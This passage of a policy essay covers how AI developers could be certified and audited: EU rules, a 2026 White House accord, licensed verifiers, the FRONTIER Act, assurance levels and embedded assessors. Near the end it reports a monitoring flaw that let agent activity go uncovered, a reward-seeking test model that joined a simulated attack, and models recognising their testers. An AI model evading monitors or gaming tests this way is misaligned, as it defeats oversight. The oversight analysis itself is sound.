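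Another part of the Act provides for outside approval of a management system, though for different products. Companies that make certain high-risk biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, may need approval from a "notified body", an assessor that a national government has designated. The body examines the company's quality management system and the product's technical documentation, and both must pass. It then audits the company periodically, and the company must tell it about planned changes to the quality system. The certificate lasts at most four years.

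The arrangement has the same two parts as nuclear and aviation approval, but few AI companies will need it. A biometrics firm can assess itself if it fully applies the official European standards, and makers of most other listed high-risk systems, such as hiring software, assess themselves whether or not they apply those standards. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system by itself, so a frontier developer comes under these rules only if it also provides a high-risk system.

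### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.

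Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now follows up on the promises. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it started work in October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents.

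The accord had no deadlines until December, when the task force agreed some with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

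The auditors will arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against are in place. An experienced auditor could use that month to point out where a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standard will later be judging its own work, which American nuclear rules forbid. And since each company writes its own standards, six companies could all receive favourable reports while having quite different levels of safety.

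The administration prefers this approach over regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves some questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks reducing the risks will take robust legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in how developers race one another.

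A company that breaks the accord faces embarrassment at most, and it can hire a lenient auditor. But auditors could begin work inside six companies one year before Illinois requires any audit, and the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps". The accord's first year could show lawmakers how much access auditors get and whether any of them reports unwelcome findings.

### Britain's principles and standards

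Britain has no law aimed specifically at frontier developers. It has relied on voluntary tests by the AI Security Institute and on published good practice, beginning with a 2023 government paper that described processes a careful developer might follow. A 2025 government roadmap on AI assurance set out plans for a code of ethics for auditors and a list of the skills they need. It is sensible to prepare auditors before introducing certificates, because a certificate is of little use if nobody competent can issue it.

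The latest agreement is less specific. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" in December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted them after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. The principles commit the companies to a "human-centred approach" to AI. An auditor would need much more precise requirements to find a company in breach.

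### Private verifiers with a government licence

Several proposals would have private firms oversee developers under government supervision. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls her version "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system of "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a system would oversee.

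These firms are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than developers do and that fixed rules go out of date, whereas competing verifiers could keep improving their methods. But verifiers might also compete by being lenient, because developers may prefer an easy examiner to a good one. The government's licence is supposed to prevent this, but officials would need to notice that a verifier had become too lenient, perhaps before anything had gone wrong.

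Connecticut's law goes furthest. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes a pilot under which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

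Accounts of California's SB 813 conflict. According to the essay, the bill would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) lists SB 813 among the year's new laws and describes a milder measure, in which a state agency convenes working groups to set standards for verifiers. The Coalition, whose experts testified on the Californian measures, adds that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. On either account, California does not yet have a working system for certifying developers.

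### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It developed out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft would also have licensed IVOs. The FRONTIER Act sorts companies partly by spending, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

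| Tier | Trigger | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | None; must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Annual audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

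The top tier would come nearest to certification because the IVO would have to judge whether a developer's framework, governance and monitoring are adequate, which no Illinois auditor has to do. This tier also covers internal use of frontier models. The IVO would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. The government could order another assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, which resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat.

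These are good defences against drift and lenient auditing, but the standard itself is loose. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. An IVO that expects $150 billion of benefits could accept the safeguards, but one that expects $80 billion could not. Either estimate would be hard to defend. An American reactor, by comparison, has to meet its safety standard however valuable its electricity is.

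A bad report from an IVO would not automatically stop a developer. The developer must say what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO must give an opinion on whether that is enough. The listed fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to refusing access or failing to report, but not to having inadequate safeguards. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

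The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. The order applies to a particular model, so the government would not have to shut down the whole company. But this is an emergency power, so a developer whose safeguards were merely poor could keep operating.

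The bill has some support among groups that favour private verification. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom also supports the government's power to revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. The sponsors say the spending thresholds would spare smaller companies (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). One sponsor, Scott Peters, wants uniform national rules instead of different ones in each state.

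The bill would create that uniformity by barring states from imposing their own rules on frontier safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The drawback is that if Congress passed the bill but the Commerce Department was slow to license any IVOs, the largest developers would be subject only to the annual compliance audit in the meantime.

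Congress may not pass the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in a House committee. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on frontier AI, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers consensus "elusive" and the principles in an earlier House report obsolete. All such plans also face a technical objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI an open problem, and giving an IVO a government licence would not solve it.

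### Compulsory insurance instead of a chosen verifier

The essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished objects to how most IVO plans are financed, because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to send competent inspectors and believe their findings.

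The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the opposite by protecting a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But with this protection, a careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence. The bill would require the government to revoke that licence if the models the IVO verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it.

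Insurers could charge lower premiums to frontier developers that monitor every internal test, just as American nuclear plants' premiums depend partly on INPO's ratings. Demand for insurance may grow without any new law, since OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic has warned investors about unpredictable legal claims.

Insurers could price cover for breaches and outages more reliably than cover for catastrophes, because they normally set premiums from records of past claims and there are no records of AI catastrophes. Insurers also cap their payouts. If a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $500 million a year. If its policy pays at most $5 billion, the insurer's expected payment is only $5 million a year, so the premium reflects about 1% of the harm. A safeguard that reduced the damage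 from $500 billion to $50 billion would not save the insurer any money, because it would still pay the full $5 billion.

Lawmakers could let a developer's insurer choose the verifier while the government sets the minimum standard. The insurer would have less reason than the developer to pick a lenient verifier, at least for losses small enough to insure. For larger losses, the government would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

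## Designing a developer certificate that resists drift

Whoever picks the verifier, a certification scheme has to specify what the verifier examines and how to keep a developer's practice from slipping between examinations. The failures at nuclear plants, Boeing and OpenAI suggest much of the answer, and recent proposals for auditing AI developers supply many of the details.

### What an assessor would examine

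*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts an auditor's evidence into four types. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and policies, shows what a company intends, and procedural evidence shows how it designed its controls. To find out whether the controls work, an auditor needs operational evidence, such as interviews and incident records, or technical evidence, such as system logs. The paper's example is Equifax, an American credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unpatched, which attackers exploited in 2017.

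An assessor of a frontier developer would need evidence of practice in at least six areas.

| What the assessor examines | What a written policy shows | What would show practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop a training run | Who may order a halt | Records of runs that staff halted, and a timed drill |
| Independence of the safety staff | Whom they report to | Who decides their pay and dismissal; cases in which their advice delayed a release |
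| Handling of alerts and dissent | The escalation procedure | A random sample of closed alerts; what happened to staff who objected |
| Security of research systems | The access rules | An attempt by the assessor to break out of a test environment |
| Internal deployment | The approval process | A comparison of the company's list of internal models with its computing records |
| Competence of named managers | Job titles and qualifications | How they handled past incidents and how they handle a simulated one |

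Gomez and colleagues suggest two especially good tests. An auditor can ask for an example of a decision that the safety framework halted or changed. If the developer cannot produce one, it may never have come near the framework's limits, or its managers may ignore the framework. The auditor would have to study some close calls to tell which. The auditor can also look for releases that went ahead despite a recorded, unresolved safety concern.

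### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | When it might be feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system and a little internal information, typically over a few weeks | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
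| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of logs, full safety cases, incident records and staff in several departments, over months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
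| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Very little | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, which was far more than the public saw. But an AAL-1 auditor cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice, so a certificate at this level would offer almost no protection against drift. AAL-2 is the lowest level that could support a useful developer certificate. Its auditors should notice negligence and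 cherry-picked test results, although a company that hid misconduct for years, as Chubu Electric did, might still pass.

Parts of AAL-2 are feasible now. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November. One assessor, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, with access to training data, monitoring systems and researchers. The team will investigate whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. This gives Apollo AAL-2 access for one important question, but it falls well short of an audit of the whole company.

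### Auditing the auditors

Lenient auditors could undermine any of these levels. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a non-profit body to oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body would write auditing standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. To limit capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

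The oversight body could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. If the two often reach different conclusions, whether a developer passes depends more on the auditor than on the developer. However, the oversight body would face a version of the FAA's problem with Boeing. If only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer, revoking one auditor's accreditation could leave some developers without an auditor.

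### An internal auditor who reports to the board

An outside assessor can do more if someone inside the company already checks its controls. Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit function, which is common in banks and listed companies. Its head reports directly to the board, so the managers being audited cannot quietly suppress a finding. The board approves an audit plan, and the team checks the models, the technical systems around them and how the company makes decisions.

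The checks behind a developer certificate go out of date at different speeds. Rules about who may approve a release rarely change, so an annual audit may be enough. New ways around a model's safeguards appear constantly, so software has to do much of the checking for them. A rapid review could cover unexpected problems, but it typically takes six to eight weeks. That might have been too slow for OpenAI in 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in started less than seven weeks after the first signs of trouble.

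Developers could staff the audit function with employees, outsiders or both. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head who can bring in outside specialists, because employees can read the most sensitive material without it leaving the company, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. The internal team cannot replace an independent assessor, because the company employs the team's head. The assessor could repeat a sample of the team's audits, and should be suspicious if the team never gives the board bad news.

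### Research and internal use within the scope

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Security audits also need to cover more than the final model, because thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

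The certificate should cover the whole company and list any exclusions. The assessor also needs a way to find systems that nobody mentioned. Computing records can help, because a large training run uses a lot of hardware for a long time. Any computing that the company cannot account for is worth investigating, because the company may be hiding a model or may not know what its own staff are running.

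A developer should need the assessor's approval for any change that loosens a requirement, to prevent a repeat of what JCO did when it rewrote its manual. The certificate should expire unless the assessor renews it.

### Resident assessors and surprise visits

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes an arrangement similar to the nuclear industry's resident inspectors. Outside evaluators would work in the developer's offices with access like that of its own risk staff. They would assess the developer continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

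In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found at least two faults. Changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A bug also left some agents' activity unmonitored. Tests of the finished model would probably have missed both faults. But METR's account does not mention any assessment of how staff respond to alerts, the step at which OpenAI's process failed that summer.

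Anthropic has since gone further, giving a METR team workspace and equipment at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, but Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of this because they limit each assessor to the access its evaluation needs.

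Residents may become too friendly with the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor whom Krywko interviewed, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Familiarity can also dull their judgement, as it may have done at Davis-Besse, where the resident inspectors knew about the rust and thought little of it. Rotating residents between companies would help, although developers would worry about their secrets reaching rivals. Making residents wait before they could work for a company they had assessed would reduce the temptation to please it. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year.

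Surprise visits by a different team would bring in people without those friendships. Their main advantage is that staff cannot prepare for them, as TEPCO's staff did for an official leak test. Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for AAL-4, but a simple version could start much sooner. At little cost, an assessor could arrive without warning and ask for the previous night's alerts and everything staff did about them, before anyone had time to tidy the records.

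### Auditors whom the developer does not choose or pay

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly under a reform that included assigning and paying them independently. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, and they want progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026. They point out that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work or fear losing access.

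Current arrangements leave these conflicts in place. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assessor that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

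Developers could instead pay a levy to the oversight body, as nuclear companies pay their regulators, and the body would assign and pay the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few auditors have the right skills, and some of those have ties to a developer.

### Protected reports and gradual penalties

Insiders exposed the problems at Millstone and TEPCO. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell a resident assessor things in casual conversation that they have not told their managers. Such conversations are less valuable under OpenAI's terms with Apollo, which bar Apollo from publishing information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

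The rule guards against publishing rumours, but private accounts from staff may be the only evidence that they are afraid to object. A certification scheme should let employees and contractors report directly to the oversight body, with legal protection against dismissal. Brundage and colleagues would add rewards at AAL-4 for reporting theft or hidden computing.

Reports and inspections will change little if the only penalty is one that nobody dares to use. The FAA's partial restrictions on Boeing suggest a series of steps:

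1. The assessor orders the company to correct a fault by a certain date.
2. If it doesn't, the assessor publicly lowers its level of assurance.
3. The company loses privileges, such as approving small model updates itself.
4. A regulator blocks its next release or stops it from using a particular model internally.
5. The regulator suspends its permission to train frontier models.

A private certifier could carry out the first two steps through its contract with the developer and could withdraw privileges it had granted. Blocking a model or stopping training would require a law.

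### Testing the process with models

Tests of models can expose faults in a developer's process, though they cannot prove that the developer is safe. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the developer's evaluations to find out whether staff ran them as described. They also check that the model they examined is the one the developer deployed.

An assessor can test a company's judgement by reaching its own conclusion from the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If an assessor often disagreed with a developer in this direction, the developer might be interpreting its thresholds too generously.

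A harder test would be to give the developer's evaluators a model with a known fault and see whether they find it. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that tends to seek rewards. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it had a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Assessors could insert such models into the normal testing process without warning, much as airport security officials test screeners by sending staff through with fake weapons. A developer that caught every planted model might still miss an unfamiliar fault, but missing several planted models would be clear evidence of a weak process.

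### How many records to sample

Suppose a developer's rules require a second person to review certain decisions, such as closing a serious alert, and staff skip the review in 2% of cases. A random sample of 50 records then has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of including at least one skipped review, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance.

Neither figure holds if the company chooses the records, because it can leave out the bad ones. The assessor also needs a complete list to choose from. A sample of the log will miss any decision that staff never logged, so starting with evidence that the company produces automatically is safer. For example, the assessor could pick training runs from the computing records and ask for the review of each one.

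As with SOC 2 audits, rare lapses are harder to find by sampling. If staff skipped 1 review in 500, an assessor who checked 150 records would have a 26% chance of finding a lapse, and would need to check about 1,500 for a 95% chance. A company may start only a few very large training runs a year, so the assessor should examine all of those and use sampling only for common decisions.

### Trying the design on the OpenAI breach

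Sampling alone would probably not have caught the alert of 27 June 2026, which OpenAI's staff allowed to pass. If there had been 2,000 alerts that quarter (an invented number), a random sample of 150 would have had a 7.5% chance of including it. An assessor who compared a list of tests with a list of what OpenAI's monitoring software covered would have been much more likely to notice that the software did not cover these tests at all.

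The two employees who had emailed executives months earlier could have taken their concerns to the oversight body. A resident assessor might also have questioned the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Either could have prevented the breach, but these chances are easier to see in hindsight. The assessor might have accepted the same innocent explanation as the on-call staff.

### Costs and limits

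Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI breach, they spent six days on site and used about $400,000 of AI services to help analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The AI agents were often unreliable, so people had to check their work.

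Qualified people are harder to find than funding. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but new staff take time to train. METR is working at Anthropic and OpenAI, so if one of its methods misses a type of problem, that problem could go undetected at both companies.

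Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from even an excellent assessor. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment. An oversight body could read the full report on the public's behalf, but each additional reader adds another way for it to leak, and thieves will target assessors. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

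Models may also change faster than assessors can report on them. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was testing them. That sign is no longer visible in newer models.
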